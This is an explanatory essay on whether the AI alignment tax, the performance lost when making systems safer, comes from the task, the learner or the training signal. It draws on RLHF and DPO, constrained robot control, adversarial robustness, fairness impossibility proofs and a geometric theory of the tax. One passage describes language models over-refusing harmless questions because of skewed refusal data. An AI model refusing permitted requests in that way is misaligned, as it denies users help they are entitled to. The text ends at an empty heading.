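# Is the alignment tax a property of the task or of the learner?

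## What the alignment tax is and what could cause it

The alignment tax is the performance an AI system loses, or the extra computing power or time its developers spend, when they make the system safer or bring its behavior closer to what people want. A chatbot that has learned to decline dangerous requests may become worse at mathematics. A simulated robot that must stay clear of hazards may reach fewer goals than one that drives straight through them. Part of the loss may come from the task itself. If the shortest path runs through a hazard, any robot that avoids the hazard must travel farther. The rest may come from the particular system and how its developers trained it, in which case a better method could recover it. Most of the evidence on how the loss divides comes from research on controlling simulated robots under safety limits and on training language models, the systems behind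 chatbots.

### The term and its history

The idea of an alignment tax predates the phrase. In *aligning adds time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one building an aligned advanced AI with reasonable care and the other cutting every corner. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. His argument relied on examples from engineering outside AI, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

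Christiano also distinguished two responses to the tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarizes. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination. The other is to reduce it by working on algorithms that are easier to align. Trying to reduce the tax is worth the effort only to the extent that the task does not determine its size.

Yudkowsky's comparison was about time, while most later measurements are about test scores. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment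 tax is the delay between having a raw model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to within three months by the time Leike wrote. Whether the tax belongs to the task or to the learner is mainly a question about the performance tax.

Leike also suggested converting lost performance into computing cost. If the aligned model matches the old score only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent. On the same accounting, four answers on a tenth of all tasks would add 30 percent. (Leike's figure is 40, which counts all four answers and not just the three extra ones.)

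"Safety tax" is a looser term. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* (2024) treats it as a synonym for "alignment tax", and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses it to cover both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a safety method. The term is more useful when it refers only to the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model, one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, loses when developers train it to be safe. Young (2026) knew of no earlier mathematical definition of the alignment tax. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* proposes one that splits the tax into a part fixed by the structure of the data and a part that shrinks as models grow.

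### How developers align a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model further on example answers until it produces answers like them.

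Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Left alone, it would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers usually maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the copy, and β sets how much that matters.

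Sources disagree even on whether a higher β raises or lowers the alignment tax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a lower β to reduce the tax, at some risk to safety, because it gives the model more freedom. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe the KL penalty as one of the standard ways to preserve abilities. They can both be right, because the penalty protects abilities the reference copy already had but also blocks improvements the model would have learned from the reward.

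Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It takes a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer and minimizes −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

m = β [ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ].

The margin m rises when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference copy, or when the rejected one becomes less likely, and the formula gives both changes equal weight. In one experiment in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model with a variant of DPO that averages over the length of the answer and adds an SFT term on the preferred answers. More than 96 percent of the margin's growth came from rejected answers becoming less likely, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before.

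Any of these stages can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new. All of a model's abilities share the same weights, so an update that makes refusals more likely may also make the model worse at arithmetic. Besides the KL penalty, the usual protection is replay, which mixes some general data back into the safety training.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, uses "alignment tax" to mean the forgetting of general abilities, which builds one cause into the definition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead reserves "tax" for abilities that training has suppressed without erasing. Under its test, the model still has an ability if a careful prompt or a few worked examples bring it back. If the model has also become worse at predicting its original pretraining text, it has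 forgotten. The distinction is useful, but a user who gets the wrong answer has lost performance either way, so it is safer to define the tax by the loss, without specifying the cause.

### The choice of baseline

The measured size of the alignment tax depends on which model is used as the baseline. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the pretrained model's score on general tests minus the safety-trained model's score. Their experiments, however, start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. A pretrained model does badly on tasks that require following instructions, so when it is the baseline, gains from instruction tuning can hide losses from safety training. An instruction-tuned baseline removes most of those gains from the comparison, but it may already have had some safety training, in which case the comparison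 misses part of the tax.

The cleanest baseline for measuring the alignment tax is a "helpful-only" model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o by filtering safety-related questions and refusals out of the training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. The difference in performance between such a model and its safety-trained counterpart approximates the tax from safety training alone. Outside researchers seldom have access to both models.

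In Yuan's experiment, "alignment tax" means the performance lost to preference training in general, since the baseline was a model after SFT and the preference data concerned correctness and writing style rather than safety. The loss varied widely by test. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from company filings, by 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls, and by 30 points at sorting requests under one of five labels. The average drop of about 11 points is not representative of any of the three. Measured accuracy also depended on the scoring method. Partway through training, strict matching put extraction accuracy at about 62 percent, but nearly all the "errors" were differences of form, such as "1" for "Item 1", and a scorer that allowed for them gave about 99 percent.

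### A limit whose cost can be calculated

Researchers who train simulated robots can often state the safety requirement exactly. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which brings some reward and some cost, such as time spent inside a hazard. The agent should maximize its average total reward while keeping its average total cost within a fixed limit.

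The smallest example has two routes to the same place. The safe route gives a reward of 6 at a cost of 0, and the risky route gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1. An agent that takes the risky route with probability p earns 6(1 − p) + 10p = 6 + 4p on average, at an average cost of p. With no limit on cost, it should always take the risky route and earn 10. If its average cost is limited to 0.25, p cannot exceed 0.25, so it can earn at most 7 on average.

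The missing 3 is a tax that comes from the task. The calculation involves no neural network, optimizer or training run, so improving them would not recover it. Suppose a trained learner always takes the safe route and earns 6. It falls 4 short of the unconstrained 10, and 3 of that shortfall is due to the task and 1 to the learner.

| Behavior | Chance of risky route | Average cost | Average reward | Loss against 10 |
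|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with no limit | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Best under the limit of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 | 3 |
| Always the safe route | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

On a graph of reward against cost, the possible mixtures of the two routes form a straight line from 6 at cost 0 to 10 at cost 1. This line is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither safety nor performance can rise without lowering the other. The always-safe learner is on the line. It is safer than the limit requires, and its missing 1 point of reward counts as waste only because the limit treats every cost up to 0.25 as equally acceptable. A learner can also end up below the line, for instance by taking the risky route a quarter of the time and driving so badly that it averages only 6, which the always-safe learner gets at cost 0. Experiments on harder problems rarely find the true frontier. They produce an empirical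 frontier, the best outcomes that some set of trained systems reached, and the true frontier may lie above it.

Many training methods replace the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ on each unit of cost. At λ = 4, every mixture of the two routes scores equally well, so training has difficulty settling on the right one.

"Task" here has to include what the agent can observe. Suppose the risky route actually has a cost of 2 on half of all days and 0 on the other half, and a sign at the fork shows which kind of day it is. The agent can then take the risky route on every zero-cost day and on a quarter of the others, stay within the same limit, and earn 8.5. The tax set by the task is now 1.5, half of what it was. An agent too simple to use the sign still earns only 7, and the additional 1.5 it loses is due to the learner.

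### When the tax comes out negative

Alignment work sometimes improves performance, which Leike calls a negative performance tax. Human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given examples to work from. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that a prompt could also improve performance, without retraining. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On coding tests, it lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

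That result is relevant to whether the tax belongs to the task or the learner, because the prompt and tests stayed the same and only the model's size determined whether there was a tax or a bonus. The pattern did not hold on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size. Incidental formatting choices changed the Lambada score much more than the prompt did.

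The main objection to the label is that the gains attributed to safety came from elsewhere. RLHF usually trains a model to be useful and harmless in the same run, and the result is compared with a baseline that was neither. According to the objection, a second model trained only for usefulness would do at least as well, so harmlessness still lowers performance. The same objection could apply to the prompt in the experiment by Askell and colleagues, because none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful.

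The two-route example gives the objection some support. An agent that starts out always taking the safe route and then learns to use its limit fully goes from 6 to 7, so its tax is −1 measured from its own starting point. The limit still keeps it 3 below the best unconstrained agent. A negative tax therefore shows that the starting model had room to improve, but the task may still impose a substantial positive tax. The label does fit a method that makes a model both safer and more capable than the best training for capability alone would, but a comparison with a pretrained model cannot establish that.

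### The training signal as a third cause

The alignment tax could come from the task, the learner or the training signal. The task is the environment, the two goals and the available information. The learner is the architecture, its size, the optimizer, the update rule and the way training enforces the constraint. The training signal is the data and the reward model used to teach the learner what people want. Asking only about the task and the learner leaves out this signal, and even a flawless learner on an easy task will do badly if the signal is wrong.

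If a faulty sensor in the two-route example reports a cost of 2 for each risky trip instead of 1, a perfect optimizer keeps p at 0.125 and earns 6.5 instead of 7. The sensor causes this half-point loss, and improving the optimizer would not help because it already meets the wrong limit exactly.

This kind of error can arise in many ways with language models. If the examples of refusal include harmless questions that merely resemble harmful ones, the model learns to over-refuse, and a usefulness test will then show a tax that the safety goal did not require. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes part of the tax to SFT data that is too narrow and recommends more varied examples. In Yuan's experiment, most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers, and the 30-point drop occurred on the task whose correct answer is a single label. Yuan does not claim that this mismatch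 caused the drop, and three tasks would be too few to show whether it did. Reward models have a related weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both reward models and benchmark scores as proxies that can diverge from their targets once a system optimizes against them.

Sun and colleagues study interference between updates, but they also list several other contributors to the tax: data curation, misspecified objectives, the calibration of refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Data curation and misspecified objectives belong to the signal, and optimizer settings belong to the learner. Refusal calibration could belong to either. Benchmark sensitivity is a fault in the measurement, so a lower score may not mean that any ability was lost. The list leaves out the task, perhaps because it is the hardest part to isolate. In the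 example of the two routes, a line of algebra gives the best possible reward of 7, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

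## What would show that a trade-off is fundamental

A trade-off is fundamental to a task when every possible learner faces it. That includes systems nobody has built yet, so measurements of existing systems cannot show on their own that a trade-off is fundamental. But they can show that it isn't, if one system is as safe as the task requires and performs as well as the best unrestricted system.

### What failures and successes are worth

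Researchers have repeatedly failed to make image classifiers resist attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered images. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual defense, adversarial training, looks for the most damaging small alteration of each training image and trains the network on the altered version. A classifier's clean accuracy is its score on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy is its score when an attacker may alter every image within a fixed limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust classifiers with that of ordinary ones and found that no robust classifier matched the best ordinary one.

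| Images and limit on the attack | Robust classifiers | Average loss against the best ordinary classifier | Average loss against the same network design | Smallest loss against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, change to each pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, total change | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, change to each pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, change to each pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

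The losses are in percentage points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The same-design column covers only the 90 classifiers for which Bunzel had a figure for exactly the same network.

The 186 classifiers are not independent attempts, because they come from one leaderboard, depend on adversarial training, and many share a handful of network designs. If adversarial training has a flaw, they probably all have it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) has the same weakness. It found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet classifiers were easier to fool, but all 18 were trained on the same images. In their survey of AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban asked whether studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which differences in method explained the disagreements, rather than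 counting studies for and against a claim. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some small reported losses may therefore be noise.

An apparent success at avoiding the trade-off also needs checking. Two of Bunzel's robust classifiers beat an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design by about 0.4 points. On ImageNet, however, the beaten classifier came from an older training recipe, and every robust classifier was at least 9.5 points behind the best ordinary one. Another robust classifier seemed to win by 21 points until Bunzel corrected the baseline. Even a genuine success shows only that the trade-off isn't necessary for that task, with that safety requirement and that information.

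### Four better tests

An exact solution gives the size of the tax directly, as in the example of the two routes. But problems small enough to solve exactly may not resemble the ones developers care about.

A lower bound is a proof that every learner must lose at least a certain amount. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes a narrower bound that Nakkiran proved for linear classifiers, which only add up weighted features. On one constructed problem, no such classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of the classifiers, which would make the loss a property of the learner.

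Another test, which Young proposes for individual language-model abilities, is whether the loss stops shrinking as models grow. A loss at a single size is weak evidence that a trade-off is fundamental. In one comparison in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a larger network with the same training beat a smaller one on both clean accuracy (94.2 against 92.1 percent) and robust accuracy (48.3 against 43.5 percent). The smaller network was therefore below the true Pareto frontier.

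A plateau is better evidence, but it can have a cause other than a conflict between the goals. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They extrapolated from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, though their best network reached 74 percent. They also showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90 percent as well, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. For example, an altered picture of a horse may no longer look like a horse. The ceiling came from the scoring rule, which treats the original label as correct after any permitted alteration, and a better rule could remove it.

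When a system normally learns its goals one after the other, training it on them jointly can help show whether the order causes a loss. Suppose a language model loses mathematical ability during safety training. If the same network, trained on both goals from the start with the same data and computing power, does well at both, the order caused the loss. If it still does badly, the order is probably not the cause, but the joint method could itself be flawed. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images even when every training batch included some. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not prove that the images make the loss unavoidable.

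### Dividing the work between two models

There is a simple argument that safety need not reduce performance much. A system could send harmful requests to a cautious model and all others to an unrestricted one, so its only losses would come from requests it sorted wrongly.

Suppose the unrestricted model answers 90 percent of harmless questions correctly and the cautious model 80 percent. A sorter that sends a random 2 percent of harmless questions to the cautious model gives an overall score of 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 80 = 89.8 percent, a loss of 0.2 points instead of 10. Anyone who claims that the task requires a 10-point loss has to explain why no such sorter can exist at the required level of safety. The developer still has to run a sorter and store a second model, so there is still an alignment tax in computing power. Developers already put some safeguards in separate components.

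Image classification provides a measured example close to this. Bunzel compared robust classifiers with the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 by their accuracy on unaltered images. Those designed to resist attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount were 12 points less accurate on average. The smallest loss was 4.3 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. These figures don't account for robustness, so part of MixedNUTS's advantage may come from being less robust than some competitors.

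Researchers have proved limits on what a filter can catch when it has much less computing power than the model it guards. Another limit remains no matter how much computing power the filter has.

### Identical requests

Suppose 100 people send exactly the same question about a dangerous chemical, 95 for benign reasons and five for malicious ones. A system that answers a fraction q of these requests helps, on average, 95q benign users and 5q malicious ones. If it may help no more than two malicious users on average, q cannot exceed 0.4, so on average at least 57 of the 95 benign users go without an answer.

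A larger model or a better optimizer would not change these numbers, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make the same point about people with identical records in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A decision procedure can only split such people at random, so it splits those who have the property of interest in the same proportion as those who lack it.

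New information about users can let the system serve more benign users without helping more malicious ones. Suppose 60 of the benign users and one of the malicious users can show a professional credential, which is the idea behind special access for vetted users. If the system answers all 61 and a quarter of the remaining users, it serves about 69 benign users and still helps only two malicious ones. The number of benign users without an answer falls from 57 to 26.

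The calculation assumes that the system must either answer fully or refuse. If a partial answer gave benign users 60 percent of the benefit and malicious users 20 percent of the help, sending it to everyone would do as much good as 57 full answers to benign users and as much harm as one full answer to a malicious user. The quality of a partial answer depends partly on the learner, so the learner has some effect on the trade-off even though it still cannot distinguish benign users from malicious ones.

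### A proved conflict in fairness

Some courts in the United States use risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics of COMPAS, a widely used scoring tool, found that it was more likely to overstate the risk for Black defendants and to understate it for white ones. Others replied that COMPAS scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, outside special cases, no scoring method can satisfy both sides.

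They defined three conditions. Calibration requires that, within each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 get arrested again, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who will get arrested again have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who will not.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its members who will get arrested again. Let y be the average score of those members and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to b, so

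(1 − b)x + by = b, or equivalently (1 − b)x = b(1 − y).

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, the equation gives x = 1 − y for the first group and x = (1 − y)/4 for the second. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores predict every case perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would then meet all three conditions, although it would be useless for telling people apart.

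The three conditions can all hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions hold approximately, the data must be close to one of these two cases, and closer as the permitted error shrinks.

This result is strong because it covers any procedure, including a human judge, and even one that knows the true probability for every set of recorded facts. A better learner therefore cannot avoid the trade-off, but better information could, by making prediction nearly perfect. Dropping one of the conditions also avoids it. Hardt and colleagues did not require calibration and could satisfy counterparts of both balance conditions for yes-or-no predictions. The impossibility proof depended on exact definitions of the three conditions, and few safety goals for language models are defined that exactly.

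### A proved conflict in robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which robustness must lower accuracy. Each item has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with a mean of η times the label and a variance of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99 percent of the time.

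An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that together they point to the wrong label. The strong feature hardly changes. Under this attack, a classifier that averages the weak features falls from above 99 percent accuracy to below 1 percent, while one that uses only the strong feature still scores 95 percent.

No classifier can combine the advantages of the two. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 96 percent therefore limits robust accuracy to 76 percent, and 99 percent limits it to 19 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy the limit is also 95 percent, which the strong-feature classifier reaches, so the highest possible robust accuracy is exactly 95 percent.

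The conflict arises as it does with the identical requests. An attacked +1 item whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered −1 item whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must give both the same label. The strong feature is right in 95 percent of cases and wrong in 5 percent, so each point of clean accuracy above 95 percent lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

Some later accounts misstate the theorem's scope. Bunzel cites it as showing that the trade-off is inherent, without limiting this to the constructed problem. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, although it covers every classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly states that the conflict exists for some distributions of data.

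### Whether real images force the conflict

Real images would force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness if an attacker could make images from different classes indistinguishable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Attackers in CIFAR-10 experiments may usually change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two most similar training images with different labels differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel, so an attacker could not make them identical even by changing both. The smallest gap was 0.094, in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the attack limit is the same. That figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images among more than 73,000.

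Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when classes are well separated. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, an attacker can move an image by at most r, and the classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible image. It classifies unaltered images correctly because each is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an attack, an image is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so its original label is still a nearest choice. The classes in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed are not separated this way, so the two theorems are compatible.

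The proof assumes a classifier that knows every possible image in each class, but a real learner has only examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to examples of another class than to examples of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gaps in collections of images, not in the full distribution behind them. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed attacks of practically the same size on CIFAR-10, and their human study found that about a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their labels. The classifier in the proof would be counted as correct on those images only if it disagreed with people.

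Yang and colleagues attribute the loss in practice largely to poor generalization. An adversarially trained network could fit both goals on its CIFAR-10 training images, with 99.8 percent clean accuracy and about 93 percent robust accuracy, but it reached only 83.5 and 43.5 percent on new images. The researchers then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a robust training method called TRADES. On the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, from 85.6 to 86.4 and from 46.6 to 49.0, and clean accuracy was still more than 7 points below that of an ordinary network. Some of the original loss was therefore due to the training method, but the experiment does not show what caused the rest.

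### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to raise both clean and robust accuracy, but this has not settled whether the trade-off is fundamental. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports gains in both. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off inherent to adversarial training, but cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness in general must reduce accuracy. Gains over earlier robust classifiers improve on the best results so far, but to show that the trade-off is unnecessary, a robust classifier would have to match the clean accuracy of the best ordinary one. None of those Bunzel compared, the newest from 2024, had done so.

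In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied a family of problems for which the best robust accuracy can be calculated. Each feature i has an average strength μᵢ and a variance λᵢ. The most accurate classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, which favors features with low variance. The most robust classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the attack. If all the useful features have the same variance, the two sets of weights are proportional, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

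If no single classifier is best on both clean and attacked inputs, the task imposes a loss. In one example, a task has two features with an average strength of 1 and variances of 1 and 4, and an attacker can move an input a straight-line distance of about 0.75. The most accurate classifier scores 86.8 percent on clean inputs and 66.7 percent under attack, while the most robust one scores 85.6 and 68.1 percent. More data or a better optimizer would not recover the 1.2 points of clean accuracy that the most robust classifier loses.

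Kumano also proved that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on these problems after adversarial training. In a simulation, a ten-layer model essentially reached it. So on these problems, the learner's share of the robustness shortfall can almost vanish, but the loss of clean accuracy remains. Kumano's experiments on real photographs used ordinary transformers. Nobody knows the best possible score on those photographs, so the shortfall cannot be divided between task and learner. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8 to 62.4.

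Morris and colleagues studied classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes, and put an upper limit on how far an attack of size ε moves the best boundary. The limit is a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Making the attack 100 times weaker therefore shrinks the limit by a factor of 100 for a smooth boundary and 10 for one with corners. This is consistent with Kumano's result, since a loss can be unavoidable and still become negligible as attacks weaken. But the limit is a distance, so converting it into a loss in percentage points requires knowing how many images lie near the boundary.

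For a finite set of examples, the proof by Morris and colleagues requires the number of examples to grow exponentially with the number of values in each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the required number would have thousands of digits. Real classifiers could therefore lose accuracy because they have too little data, even if the task itself required almost no loss.

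## Theories of the trade-off inside a neural network

Nobody can calculate the best possible score for a language model, so theories of its alignment tax start from the network itself. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text it reads. These lists are its internal representation, and it computes its answer from them. If safety and other abilities correspond to directions in this space of numbers, the angles between the directions might indicate how much safety conflicts with the other abilities.

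### Young's frontier

Young treats the model's state at one layer as a point in d dimensions, where d is the model's width, often a few thousand. Moving the point along the safety direction v makes the model safer. Each capability has a direction c in which its score rises fastest. Training shifts the point. The part of the shift along v is the safety gain ΔS, and the part along c is the capability change ΔC.

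The shift can be no longer than a budget B, which comes from the KL penalty. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a limit on one acts as a limit on the other. When safety and a single capability are at an angle α, the greatest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

The first term is the effect of the capability change on safety. The square root is the largest shift training can still make at right angles to c, and sin α is the fraction of that shift that counts toward safety. Every point on this curve is reachable by some shift, so the formula is exact if the assumptions hold.

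With several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of the safety direction v onto the space spanned by the capability directions. For one capability, τ = cos² α. If training must leave every capability unchanged, it can use only the component of v orthogonal to that space, so the greatest safety gain is B√(1 − τ).

Suppose a model has a width of 4,096 and 40 capabilities unrelated to safety. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average squared overlap of 1/4,096. The tax rate is therefore about 40/4,096, or 0.01, and more than 99 percent of the budget can be used for safety without reducing the other capabilities.

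Suppose there is only one capability, and its direction has a cosine of −0.6 with the safety direction. The tax rate is 0.36, so safety can rise by 0.8B without lowering the capability. Raising the safety gain from 0.8B to the maximum of B would lower the capability by 0.6B. These amounts are distances inside the network, and the theory does not convert them into test scores.

In this picture, gradient projection removes the part of each update that would change protected abilities, aiming for the 0.8B available without loss of those abilities. Averaging the weights from before and after alignment follows a straight line below the curve.

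### The part that shrinks with width

Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so some features must overlap merely because space is short. Young calls this overlap incidental. Other features overlap however wide the network is, because of the structure of the data, and this overlap is intrinsic. The scaling law separates the two:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

Here τ₀ is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps, and R(d) is roughly m/d for m capabilities whose overlap with safety is incidental. In the example with 40 capabilities, doubling the width cuts the tax rate from about 0.01 to 0.005. If the wider model also has twice as many capabilities, the rate stays at about 0.01.

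Young uses this reasoning to test whether the tax on a task stops shrinking as models grow. Young counts a tax as incidental if it keeps falling toward zero and intrinsic if it levels off, and expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fall and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off. Persuasion, for example, depends on anticipating what a reader believes and will object to, and so does manipulation.

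Width is a property of the learner, but intrinsic overlap, which remains at any width, may come from the training data rather than the task. If nearly every chemistry question in the safety data comes with a refusal, chemistry and refusal could overlap in a network of any width, and better examples might separate them. The training signal could therefore still be at fault even if the tax stops falling as networks get wider.

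The incidental term has some indirect support. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between vectors in their output layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. But those vectors represent pieces of text, and the overlap between safety and capabilities might not follow the same rule.

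### The missing sign

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, which determines whether safety and capability conflict. When α = 0, they have the same direction and the frontier becomes ΔS = ΔC, so both rise together. Young nevertheless calls this case an unavoidable trade-off and gives it the maximum tax rate of 1. The real conflict is at α = 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC.

| Cosine between safety and capability | Young's tax rate | Most safety with capability unchanged | Most safety without a capability loss | Capability change at maximum safety |
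|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −B |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8B | 0.8B | −0.6B |
| 0 | 0 | B | B | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8B | B | +0.6B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B | +B |

The third and fourth columns differ because B√(1 − τ) applies when capability cannot change at all, even to improve, whereas developers want to prevent only losses. Young derives a "negative tax" for capability changes that also help safety, but the tax rate does not reflect it. Keeping the sign of each cosine would fix the definition for a single capability. With several capabilities, the calculation would have to let each one improve but not fall.

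The error carries over into Young's first prediction, that each capability's loss after alignment will be proportional to its squared cosine. A capability with a cosine of +0.6 should improve, but squaring the cosine predicts a loss. Even for negative cosines, the square gives the wrong size of loss if training moves straight along the safety direction, because the loss is then proportional to the cosine itself. A cosine of −0.1 gives a tax rate of 0.01 but a loss of 0.1B.

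Young also predicts that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, if the capability helps one and hurts the other. If the two goals are perpendicular and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability, fixing the capability raises the largest equal gain from 0.71 to 0.82 on Young's scale. But this rise occurs only because the scale divides each gain by the maximum still achievable, which the constraint lowers. The largest equal gain in absolute terms remains 0.71B. An added constraint cannot improve the best achievable result, although it might help an optimizer that was falling short of it.

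### How the assumptions compare with measurements

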